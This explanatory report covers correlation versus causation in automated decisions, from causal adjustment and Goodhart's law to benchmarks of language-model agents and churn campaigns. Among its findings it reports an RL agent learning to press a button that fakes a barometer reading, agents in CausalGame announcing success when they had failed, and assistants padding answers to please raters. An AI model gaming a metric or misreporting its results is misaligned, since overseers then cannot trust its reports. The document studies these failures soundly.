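# Correlation mistaken for cause in automated decisions

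## Prediction, intervention and proxies: the basic ideas

A correlate of an outcome is anything that tends to occur together with it, for whatever reason. Automated systems that learn from historical records are good at finding correlates of profit or survival, and many then act on what they find. If a correlate does not cause the outcome, producing more of the correlate may change nothing or do harm, while the system's own figures look good.

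### Seeing and setting

Ice cream sales rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather increases both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this old example in a textbook chapter, *The Effects of Interventions*, to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Someone who learns that sales were high last week should expect that crime was high too, but someone who shuts every ice cream shop should not expect crime to change. Pearl and colleagues write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happened to take the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if somebody set X to x for everyone. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*. Unlike observation, it stops the variable's usual causes from determining its value.

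The *causal effect* of an action is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with not taking it:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

Both terms concern the same people at the same time. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, points out that nobody can observe both, since a hospital either ran a programme last year or did not. Every study therefore compares different people or hospitals, and needs some argument that this comparison can substitute for the term that was not observed.

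Observing that X is 1 and setting X to 1 can imply very different probabilities for Y. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a hidden factor U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy U. Without intervention, Y is 1 whenever X is 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. If someone forces X to 1, Y still copies U, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = p. If p is 0.01, X predicts Y perfectly, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at 0.01.

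### Where the gap comes from

Hot weather in the ice cream example is a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the correlate and the outcome and so links them in the data. Most confounders are harder to spot. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, use the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths as an example. Women who smoke also differ from other women in diet, drinking and access to prenatal care, all of which affect the risk to the child, so a raw comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of smoking with the effects of these other differences.

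Sometimes the supposed effect is the cause. Umbrellas are correlated with rain, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that carrying one will not make it rain. Reverse causation is less obvious when both directions sound plausible. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a University of Winnipeg study that linked heavy texting among teenagers to "shallowness". Media outlets took it as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but shallow teenagers may be more drawn to texting, or some common factor may cause both.

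A third source of the gap is what people did while the records were accumulating. Suppose a school tutors every pupil who fails a mock exam, and nearly all of them then pass the real one. A model trained on the school's files would rate a failed mock as harmless, but if the head teacher cut the tutoring because of that forecast, more pupils would fail. The way people acted while the records were accumulating is called the *base policy*, and the data reflect its effects. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Past decisions can hide an outcome, as when a judge detains a defendant and nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial (the "selective labels" problem). They can also change the outcome, as the tutoring did. If an organisation has since adopted something that helps, a model trained on older records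 will overstate today's risk, and researchers call such forecasts "zombie predictions".

All of these are problems of *observational data*, meaning records of what happened when nobody assigned the action at random. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases cannot show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Any causal conclusion from such data depends on an assumption that the data cannot test, and a wrong assumption does as much damage in a large sample as in a small one.

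### Adjusting for a confounder

When an analyst knows what the confounder is and has recorded it, there is a remedy. Call the confounder Z. The adjustment formula is:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The analyst calculates the probability of the outcome among cases with X = x separately for each value of Z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value of Z is in the whole population. The observed probability P(Y = y | X = x) averages the same quantities but weights them by P(Z = z | X = x), the share of cases with X = x that have Z = z. Confounding affects the observed probability only through those weights. The formula works because setting X changes neither the make-up of the population nor how Y responds to X and Z.

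In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell with 700 patients, a drug helps both sexes. Among men, 93% recover with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% recover with it and 69% without it. But women, who recover less often either way, took it much more: 263 women and 87 men took the drug, while 80 women and 270 men did not. When the sexes are pooled, about 78% of takers recovered against 83% of the others, so the drug looks harmful, and a system trained on the pooled records would have withheld it. Weighting each sex's recovery rates by its share of all the patients (357 men, 343 women) gives 83.2% recovery with the drug and 78.2% without, a benefit of about five percentage points.

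The formula fails if nobody recorded the confounder. Other variables can sometimes take its place, but only someone who knows how the system works can say which ones. Hernán and colleagues note that an algorithm that ignores causal structure will give no warning that a variable is missing. Adjusting for a badly measured confounder, such as self-reported income, removes only part of the confounding. Adjusting for everything in the database is no safer. Birthweight is correlated with both maternal smoking and infant death, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, so when analysts adjust for birthweight, smoking wrongly appears to protect small babies.

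It also fails if some action was never tried in some group. Labrecque imagines a prenatal programme that only tertiary (specialised) hospitals have adopted. The term in the sum for ordinary hospitals with the programme then has no data, but regression software will still return a number. In Labrecque's example the programme does nothing in tertiary hospitals, so the estimated effect is zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the programme does nothing anywhere. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists reasons why actions are missing from historical data, including cost, ethical objections and plain oversight. This is a particular problem for automated systems, because they often propose new actions that the base policy never took.

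### Why random assignment works

In a *randomised experiment*, the action is assigned at random. Nothing about a person can then influence whether they receive it, so the weights P(Z = z | X = x) and P(Z = z) differ only by chance. This holds for every Z, including those nobody has thought of, so no adjustment is necessary. Randomisation also rules out reverse causation, because the outcome cannot influence an assignment made before it.

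In Labrecque's example, 2.6 newborns per thousand die in hospitals without the programme and 2.3 in hospitals with it. If a coin toss decided which hospitals got the programme, 2.6 is also a fair estimate of the death rate the programme hospitals would have had without it, and the effect is a reduction of 0.3 deaths per thousand. But if hospitals chose for themselves and the better ones were keener to join, 2.6 is not a fair estimate of that rate.

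Web companies routinely run randomised experiments, which they call A/B tests. They often withhold the action from a randomly chosen group, called a *holdout*. But participants in experiments can drop out or fail to take the medicine being tested, and in much of health and social policy an experiment would be too slow or unethical.

### How an accurate prediction can misdirect action

Not every decision needs causal knowledge. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance with one who considers taking an umbrella to work. The rain dance is worthwhile only if it causes rain. The umbrella needs nothing more than a good forecast. They write the payoff as π, the action as X₀ and the outcome as Y, and split the value of changing the action in two:

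dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term requires a forecast of Y, because the usefulness of an umbrella depends on the rain. The second term contains the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for umbrellas. Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements, which are futile if the patient dies too soon to benefit. Using Medicare claims, they estimated that giving the operations of the 10% of recipients at highest risk of death to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year. The forecast is enough there because the decision depends on who will live long enough to benefit, and the benefit of surgery to survivors is well understood.

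Problems arise when people use a model that only predicts an outcome to decide how to change it. Even a model that is right about every case doesn't show which actions would help. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which heart failure patients will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save their lives.

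Even a sensible doctor can go wrong with such a forecast, because the right response depends on how past patients were treated. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer patient who a model predicts will live two months. If the model learned from patients who had received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might prolong life. If it learned from patients who had already had the heaviest treatment, palliative care is kinder. In one calculation, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so that they match the average outcomes, and the decision-maker reasons flawlessly but is mistaken about how much treatment past patients received. Seeing the forecast leads this person to switch from an action with an expected outcome of 2 to one with an expected outcome of 1. Disclosing the average past treatment is enough to restore the better choice.

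Accurate predictions also do not determine whom to help. Raji and colleagues distinguish between helping the people who are expected to fare worst without help and helping those who would benefit most from it. Homeless services in the United States have widely used a score that identifies the first group. Putting the worst-off first is a defensible value, but with a limited budget it may achieve less on average. Raji and colleagues want organisations to make that choice openly instead of adopting whichever one is built into a tool.

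### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *policy* is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal that matters, and a *proxy objective* is a proxy that a system is tasked with maximising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in past data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. The correlation was observed under the old way of acting, but maximising the proxy is an intervention, so the outcome depends on what each new policy would cause.

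In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known version is Marilyn Strathern's, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the proxy further stops advancing the goal, from a strong form, where it sets the goal back. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, where the correlation disappears but progress toward the goal continues. A broken correlation is therefore a warning of harm but not proof of it.

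*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, announced the paper in *New paper*, which illustrates all four with the example of height and basketball.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest proxy also picks a lot of noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer will not match the best player in the world, who stood 6 feet 3 at the time. Picking on the proxy still beats picking blindly.
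- **Extremal.** Very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Other people learn which proxy is in use and bend it to their own ends. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

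Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, a system does not need to be very powerful to run into the causal kind.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant according to what the decision-maker interferes with. *Metric manipulation* changes only the measure itself, as when a teacher alters the grades. It does not matter how grades and learning were connected before. *Intermediary intervention* acts on a link between the goal and the measure. Aspirin can bring down a fever, and with it the thermometer reading, without treating the infection. *Shared cause intervention* acts on a factor that drives both. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise scores on two different tests, and afterwards the score on one is a poorer guide to the score on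 the other. The goal may well improve in this case, but the measure becomes less useful for further decisions.

Mistaking a confounded correlate for a cause and then trying to change it counts as metric manipulation, even though nobody meant to cheat. A marketing agent does this if it steers shoppers to a product only because valuable customers tend to view it, and a chat assistant may do it by padding its answers because human raters have favoured long ones. A correlate can help find cases where an outcome is likely, but producing the correlate won't bring about the outcome. For example, someone who wants to stand in the rain can look for people carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain.

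### An agent that can alter its own predictor

A system that learns by trial and error constantly intervenes and sees the results. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) uses a toy problem to test whether this lets the system avoid the difficulties above. A dog wants to go for a walk, with a coat if it will rain and without one if it will be sunny. Air pressure determines the coming weather with 90% reliability, and a barometer in the house shows the pressure with 90% reliability. The barometer has a button that sets its reading to high. The dog earns 8 points for sun without a coat and 4 for rain with one, and loses 8 for either mistake. It also loses 1 point each time it waits a turn or presses the button.

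Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. When the agent could observe the pressure directly, DQN found the best strategy every time. When the pressure was hidden, DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a genuine high reading, and averaged 4.15 points. In a second version, where the pressure tended to persist from one turn to the next, DQN again pressed the button in every run and averaged 0.87 points, while A2C averaged 3.58.

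Ashton hypothesises that DQN credited the button with good weather it had not caused. DQN learns from a stored memory of past experiences, and that memory did not record whether the agent had pressed the button before a given reading. Although DQN had pressed the button and experienced the consequences many times in training, its data mixed the high readings it had set with genuine ones, which usually preceded sunshine. A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following, so the effects of habitually pressing the button show up in its results. Ashton cautions that A2C's success could be an artefact of this small environment, and thinks that adding past actions to what the agent observes may solve the problem.

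## A marketing agent and the product that valuable customers view

Some companies now let AI agents search their customer records and plan marketing campaigns. In July 2026, *The Correlation masquerade*, from the marketing technology newsletter Humans of Martech, described how such an agent might go wrong. The agent finds that the customers with the highest lifetime value, meaning the total profit or revenue a firm expects from one customer, all viewed a certain product. It therefore makes that product a mandatory step in the welcome flow, the series of messages and screens for new customers, and applies the same rule elsewhere. If the product did not make those customers valuable, the company may lose money while the agent's own metrics look good.

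The scenario is hypothetical. The newsletter describes what an agent "could find" and names no company where this happened. It quotes four people, including Jason Dobbs of Kumo.ai, who warns against letting an agent optimise on historical correlations "with unbounded authority". Dobbs and another of the four, Anthony Rotio of GrowthLoop, work for companies that sell software to marketers. GrowthLoop is also one of the newsletter's commercial partners.

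GrowthLoop's blog post *The agentic marketing trap* also uses an invented example. A pet food company's best customers walk their dogs often, so an agent recommends offering them a dog-walking service. If these customers spend freely because they enjoy being with their pets, a hired walker takes away part of what made them loyal. The records also link spending to owners who walk their own dogs, and the service would reduce even that correlate. The post calls such situations "very real and common" but cites no case, and it ends by promoting GrowthLoop's product. A commercial motive doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but neither piece offers evidence of how often agents make this mistake.

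People make the same mistake when no agent is involved. Simon Lejeune of Wealthsimple, a financial company, gives the newsletter the example of a shop that cuts an item's price by 10% on Black Friday and sells 25% more of it. An item that was not on sale also sold 5% more, so the shop can't credit the whole increase to the discount.

### Nineteen million blank emails

The newsletter also describes a real case in which Jeff Lee, who works at the meditation app Calm, accidentally sent 19 million emails that were "basically blank" and got a very high open rate. No agent scaled up this human mistake, but Lee worries that an AI system told to maximise opens would send more blank emails.

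People decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the open rate depends on things like the sender and the subject line, and is a poor measure of whether the message was worth reading. Lee doesn't give the open rate or compare it with that of a normal email to the same people, so the blankness may have had nothing to do with the opens. If blank emails do attract opens, an agent that copied the blankness would raise the open rate but annoy millions of people. Otherwise, it would be copying an irrelevant feature of a mailing that did well for some other reason.

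### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers of two types: enthusiasts, worth $500 each, and casual customers, worth $100 each. Enthusiasts often seek out a particular product, and 60% of them have viewed it, compared with 10% of casual customers. Suppose also that viewing the product doesn't affect how much anyone spends.

| | Enthusiasts | Casual customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
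| Value of each customer | $500 | $100 | $180 on average |
| Viewed the product | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Did not view it | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 |

The agent begins with a query: how does the value of customers who viewed this product compare with that of the others? The answer is correct:

Viewers: (12,000 × $500 + 8,000 × $100) / 20,000 = $340

Non-viewers: (8,000 × $500 + 72,000 × $100) / 80,000 = $140

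The whole gap of $200 comes from the mix of customers. Enthusiasts make up 60% of viewers but only 10% of non-viewers.

The agent then forecasts that every newcomer who views the product will be worth $340, as current viewers are. For the next 100,000 newcomers, if they have the same mix of types as current customers, this is $160 each above the current average of $180, a predicted gain of $16 million. If V is a customer's value and X = 1 means that the customer views the product, the agent used the average of V given X = 1, which is $340, but it needed the average of V under do(X = 1). The adjustment formula gives that average as 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $100 = $180, and gives the same result for do(X = 0). But the formula requires each customer's type, and companies don't record enthusiasm directly, so they have to guess it from behaviour, such as which products a customer views.

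The agent then requires newcomers to view the product page. Enthusiasts still spend $500 each. If the extra step drives away 5% of casual newcomers, or 4,000 people worth $100 each, the company loses $400,000 and earns $17.6 million from all newcomers instead of $18 million.

Finally, the agent reports that the share of customers who viewed the product has risen from 20% to 100%. The agent sets this number directly, so it would be 100% even if every casual newcomer had left. Lifetime value takes months or years to observe, and until then the agent has only forecasts. Its old model forecasts $340 for each of the 96,000 people who stayed, about $32.6 million in total.

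The real figures may also be reassuring when they arrive. Dividing $17.6 million among 96,000 customers gives $183 each, slightly more than the old average of $180, because everyone who left was a low spender. A manager who compared the two averages would conclude that the step had helped a little. The loss shows up only in the total, or in the average over all 100,000 people who arrived, which has fallen from $180 to $176.

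The roll-out also makes the company's data less useful. Before it, the company could use product views to pick out likely enthusiasts, for example to invite them to a launch. Now that everyone has to view the product, views no longer help to identify them. And because the new customers include no non-viewers, the company can't use their records to find out what would have happened without the step.

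If the company had assigned the step at random, it could easily have rejected the agent's forecast. With this spread of values, a few dozen newcomers in each group would normally be enough to rule out a gain of $160 each, once their spending was known. Showing that the step did harm would be much harder, because detecting the actual loss of $4 each would take around 25,000 newcomers in each group.

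### Answering causal questions

Whether this could happen in practice depends partly on whether agents built on language models would infer the rule from the query. GrowthLoop calls such models "causal parrots" that present correlations as causes.

The early evidence supported GrowthLoop's view. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test with more than 200,000 items. Each item describes the correlations among some variables and gives a causal claim, and the model has to judge whether the claim follows. The variables are abstract symbols, so a model can't rely on what it has read about smoking or the weather. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), the language models of the time scored close to random. Extra training helped only on questions that resembled the training examples, and the models failed again when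 the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

A year later Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the scores of five models without retraining them. They split each problem into fixed sub-questions and added each answer to the prompt for the next one. The sub-questions follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding which causal links are compatible with a set of correlations. The improvement persisted when they renamed variables and paraphrased the questions, which suggests that the models of 2024 could do the individual steps but did not combine them on their own.

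*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on classic statistical pitfalls such as confounding and found that even the best models of the time drew confident but flawed conclusions.

Models available in late 2026 do much better when the question is explicit. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tested 17 models in simulated worlds with 10 to 30 variables, where the models could request observational data or run interventions. On questions that stated exactly what to find out, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of the models reached at least 96% accuracy in their best set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% on a harder set that included decisions, such as choosing a treatment that improves one outcome without harming another.

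Business records are messier because the cause may not appear as a variable. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, simulated a supply chain in which some producers delivered poor goods, but no field in the data recorded quality. The model had to trace lost sales back through stores and a wholesaler, then list the supplier-product combinations responsible. The score was the number of combinations on both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number on at least one of them.

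Łabędzki and colleagues tested 15 configurations of models, with 20 runs each. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort did best, with an average of 0.87. They also wanted a measure that penalises inconsistency, and defined business utility as:

utility = m × exp(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

Here m is the mean score and CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the standard deviation is 10% of the mean, utility is about a quarter lower than the mean score. GPT-5.4's utility was 0.70, and Łabędzki and colleagues judged most of the configurations too unreliable to work unsupervised. These models are several releases old, and the task was easier than the marketing agent's in one respect, because the prompt asked for a cause.

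### Deciding what to test

An agent usually has to design an experiment to find out whether a correlate is a cause. The second half of ACED measures this ability. Output has dropped in a simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. The agent sees a reported outcome, but the simulator scores its recommendation on a true objective that it never sees. To pass, the agent must explain the cause correctly and recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best intervention the researchers found in their own search.

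GPT-6 Astra passed on both counts in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it had scored 96% on the explicit questions. Each case contains a trap for agents that pick a fix from correlations alone. For five of the nine kinds of trap, the table shows the share of cases in which the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

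| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded correlate looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A selection process has filtered the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| One control changes the reported outcome but not the true objective | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |

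The confounded correlate is like the product in the welcome flow, and the control that changes only the reported outcome is like a trick that raises the open rate. These three models avoided both more than half the time. They may have avoided them more often than the table shows, because an agent can identify the right control and still fail by setting it to the wrong level.

A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, and then tested them, repaired nearly as many systems as the best model (51% against 53%). Correlations are therefore a good source of ideas if an experiment follows. Once agents had tried a fix that worked, they recommended it 95% of the time, but they had more trouble finding one. The GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in about 90% of cases, compared with only 44% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the GPT-6 models often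 missed the right level or combination. In some of these systems, the correlation in the records points the wrong way.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) also traces the difficulty to the experiments. It removes meaningful variable names and has agents investigate simulated systems on a limited budget. Experiment design accounted for 94.4% of traceable errors in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones. In the linear systems, few errors came from the inferences agents drew afterwards. However, in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, agents already had enough data to identify the direct causes but did not construct the estimate needed to identify them.

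Records that contain only survivors can also mislead, and the marketing agent has this problem because its customer averages omit newcomers who leave. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, had 30 models design drones for dangerous missions. Each model could send out up to 200 drones in ten batches, but could inspect only those that returned. In one family of scenarios, most returning drones have damaged antennas because a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response to the damage, would therefore make drones less likely to survive.

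The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the model's written explanation, so many good designs probably came from trial and error. Allowing more reasoning did not consistently improve results. In 39 sessions, the agent announced success although the measured survival rate was well below the winning threshold.

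### When the user only wants advice

In all of these tests, the model's task is to find causes. The newsletter's agent is instead asked to raise customer value, so it would have to consider causation without being prompted. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that use AI, each with a correlation too weak to support a causal claim. In one, firms that adopted AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

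Each scenario had two versions, and four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered each version ten times. In one version, the user asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other, the user asked for management advice to present at a meeting. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

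Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, but only 7% to 18% of the advisory ones were. Of the 35 cautious advisory answers, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a proposal or a way to justify one, and only one of the 200 answers was cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, without mentioning any particular problem, and 73% to 100% of the new answers were cautious.

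These models could clearly distinguish correlation from causation, so "causal parrots" describes them poorly, but they rarely mentioned the distinction unless asked. This contrast is partly due to the prompts, since the academic version included an explicit request for causal scrutiny and some of the advisory versions gave little opportunity for it. For example, one user had already been told to introduce AI across a department and wanted to know where to start. An answer that doesn't mention confounding might still recommend something sensible.

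The study is also small. None of the scenarios is about marketing, all the prompts were in Japanese, and newer models may behave differently. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own, although Okumura graded 50 of them blind and agreed with 90% of its grades. Still, the drop from nearly all answers to fewer than one in five, in every model, is too large for grading errors to explain. It suggests that a high score on explicit causal questions is weak evidence about how a model will behave when a manager asks it for a plan.

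### Running a simulated business

An agent that gives advice answers once, but an agent that runs a business sees the results of its decisions and can correct them. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put 16 models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. The agent's own mistakes distort its sales records. When a shelf is empty, the records don't show the sales the shop would have made. When a delivery to a restaurant falls short, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. An agent that mistakes either pattern for weak demand will buy less and make the problem worse.

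Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. A scripted expert that used the same information made $10,795. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined in more detail all bought less produce than the fixed rule.

They also read the agents' notes and reasoning from 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4% of these quarters, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the fall in orders. In only 3.7%, it also protected all six of its regular customers against further shortfalls within three days. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but did not act in time in any of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and did not start protecting customers until day 71.

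Gemini 4 Argon got this right in one run. It had protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it compared them with the other four and found that the protected customers were ordering as much as before, while the others' orders had roughly halved. It protected the other four that same morning. Treating some customers differently had given the agent a comparison group, although this was not a randomised experiment. The marketing agent gave up its comparison group when it made the product compulsory for everyone.

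Other simulations give a similar picture of overall performance:

- Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, had agents run a software start-up for 500 days, with decisions about prices, research and advertising. Customer satisfaction was hidden, and each customer group responded differently to each advertising channel. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the $1 million they started with, but no model beat a rule-based program.
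- Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, used real Alibaba listings to build an online shop that buys from suppliers and sells to other businesses. Across 15 models, 51% of runs lost money. The best strategy that human experts designed earned more than twice the average of the best model.
- *KiranaBench* (2026) simulates a neighbourhood shop for 30 days. A scripted shopkeeper earns about 103,000 rupees, while the best single run by a model earned about 37,000. Two models lost more than a shop with no manager, because they kept ordering goods that they could not sell.

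An agent can earn low profits because it ran out of cash, set bad prices or forgot its plan, so low profits alone don't show that it mistook a correlate for a cause. Only Bansal and colleagues traced a particular causal mistake through the agents' notes. In nearly four-fifths of the quarters they examined, the agent never wrote that its own shortfalls had reduced orders. In the rest, it noted this but usually failed to act in time.

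### What direct evidence is missing

None of these experiments reproduces the newsletter's scenario. The agents in ACED know that something is broken and that they should experiment, and Okumura's models never carry out their own advice. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most benchmarks test whether a model can identify or explain causes in a given context. Few measure whether that ability leads to better decisions.

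A direct test would give an agent records like those in the worked example and ask it to raise lifetime value, without mentioning causation. The agent would be able to change what every newcomer sees, and the test would check whether it tried the change on a random sample first. Without such a test, nobody knows how often current agents would make every newcomer view the product. The results so far suggest that most leading models would spot the flaw if a colleague asked about it, but Okumura's results give reason to doubt that they would raise it themselves.

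There is little evidence from real companies either. Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, told Newsweek that much of the experimental evidence on AI in marketing concerns tools that assist people (Daftari, 2026, *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing*). Researchers know much less about whether giving agents more autonomy adds commercial value, especially after accounting for the cost of oversight and the effect on long-term customer relationships. In one experiment that Acar describes, teams working with AI agents produced 50% more advertisements per worker, but their campaigns did not perform significantly better overall. Researchers have run randomised experiments on real customers for an older kind of automated marketing, in which a model predicts which customers are about to leave.

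## Retention campaigns aimed at customers likely to leave

Subscription businesses call the loss of customers *churn*. Mobile phone companies lose roughly 15% to 30% of their customers a year. Many firms used to offer a deal only when a customer rang to cancel, but they increasingly try to act earlier. A model trained on past records of which customers left gives each current customer a risk score. The firm then contacts the people with the highest scores and offers them a discount, a gift or a better plan.

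A churn score estimates how likely a customer is to leave if the firm does nothing. To choose whom to contact, the firm needs to know how much its offer would change that likelihood. This change is called the offer's uplift.

### Risk and uplift

Let Y(0) be 1 if a customer leaves without an offer, Y(1) be 1 if the same customer leaves after getting one, and X be what the firm knows about the customer. For departures, the two ways of choosing people that Raji and colleagues distinguish look like this:

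Target by risk: make the offer if E[Y(0) | X] > t

Target by uplift: make the offer if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

The threshold t depends on the budget and on what an offer costs. The rules can choose different people, as four invented customers show.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without the offer | Chance of leaving with the offer | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is moving abroad | 90% | 90% | 0 |
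| Ben uses the service less each month | 60% | 75% | −15 |
| Chloe is comparing prices | 40% | 15% | +25 |
| Dan is content | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If the firm does nothing, it can expect to lose 1.95 of the four customers. If it has the budget for two calls and chooses customers by risk, it calls Ana and Ben. Ana leaves anyway, but the call reminds Ben what he is paying for, which raises the expected loss to 2.10. Calling only Chloe would reduce the expected loss to 1.70. A more accurate churn model wouldn't help, because the risks in the table are already exact.

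Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy, calls customers like Chloe "persuadables" and customers like Ben "sleeping dogs". A campaign that saves more customers than it drives away can still do harm in some groups. If there are enough sleeping dogs, a campaign can do harm overall.

### A campaign that drove customers away

Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested a popular kind of retention campaign. Earlier studies had found that customers who overspend because their plan doesn't suit their usage are more likely to leave. This suggested that moving these customers to a cheaper plan would keep them. A South American mobile phone company hoped the approach would work, but its managers were unsure how customers would react and agreed to a randomised experiment.

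The company's customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month, with a bonus, and paid extra without a bonus if they ran out. The experiment included 64,147 people who had spent more than $47 in each of the previous three months and would have saved money on a larger monthly plan. The company phoned a randomly chosen 54,089 of them, recommended one of its two largest plans, and offered those who accepted $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

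Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the campaign left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. The campaign therefore caused about 1,900 more customers to leave. Among those who stayed, monthly spending changed by the same amount in both groups, so no gain in revenue offset the loss.

The experiment tests whether a company can reduce churn by campaigning against something correlated with it, in this case overspending. It does not directly test targeting by risk, because the company chose customers for overspending and did not use a churn score. It also does not show that overspending has no effect on churn, because only 828 people, or 1.5% of those in the campaign, accepted the offer. The company could not set customers' plans, only decide who got a call about them, and the call itself affected customers apart from any change of plan.

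Ascarza and colleagues propose two such effects. One is that the call broke a habit. Many customers stay with a plan or a company because they never think about switching, and once the call prompted them to consider another plan, they may have looked at competitors too. In support of this, 8.2% of the people who turned down the offer later changed plans anyway, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for recorded characteristics related to whether people accepted. They could not see whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

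The call may also have drawn customers' attention to their past spending, an effect Ascarza calls "a wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. This would explain why the campaign raised departures more among people whose usage was erratic or falling. The increase was 4.6 percentage points among customers with falling usage and 2.4 points among the rest.

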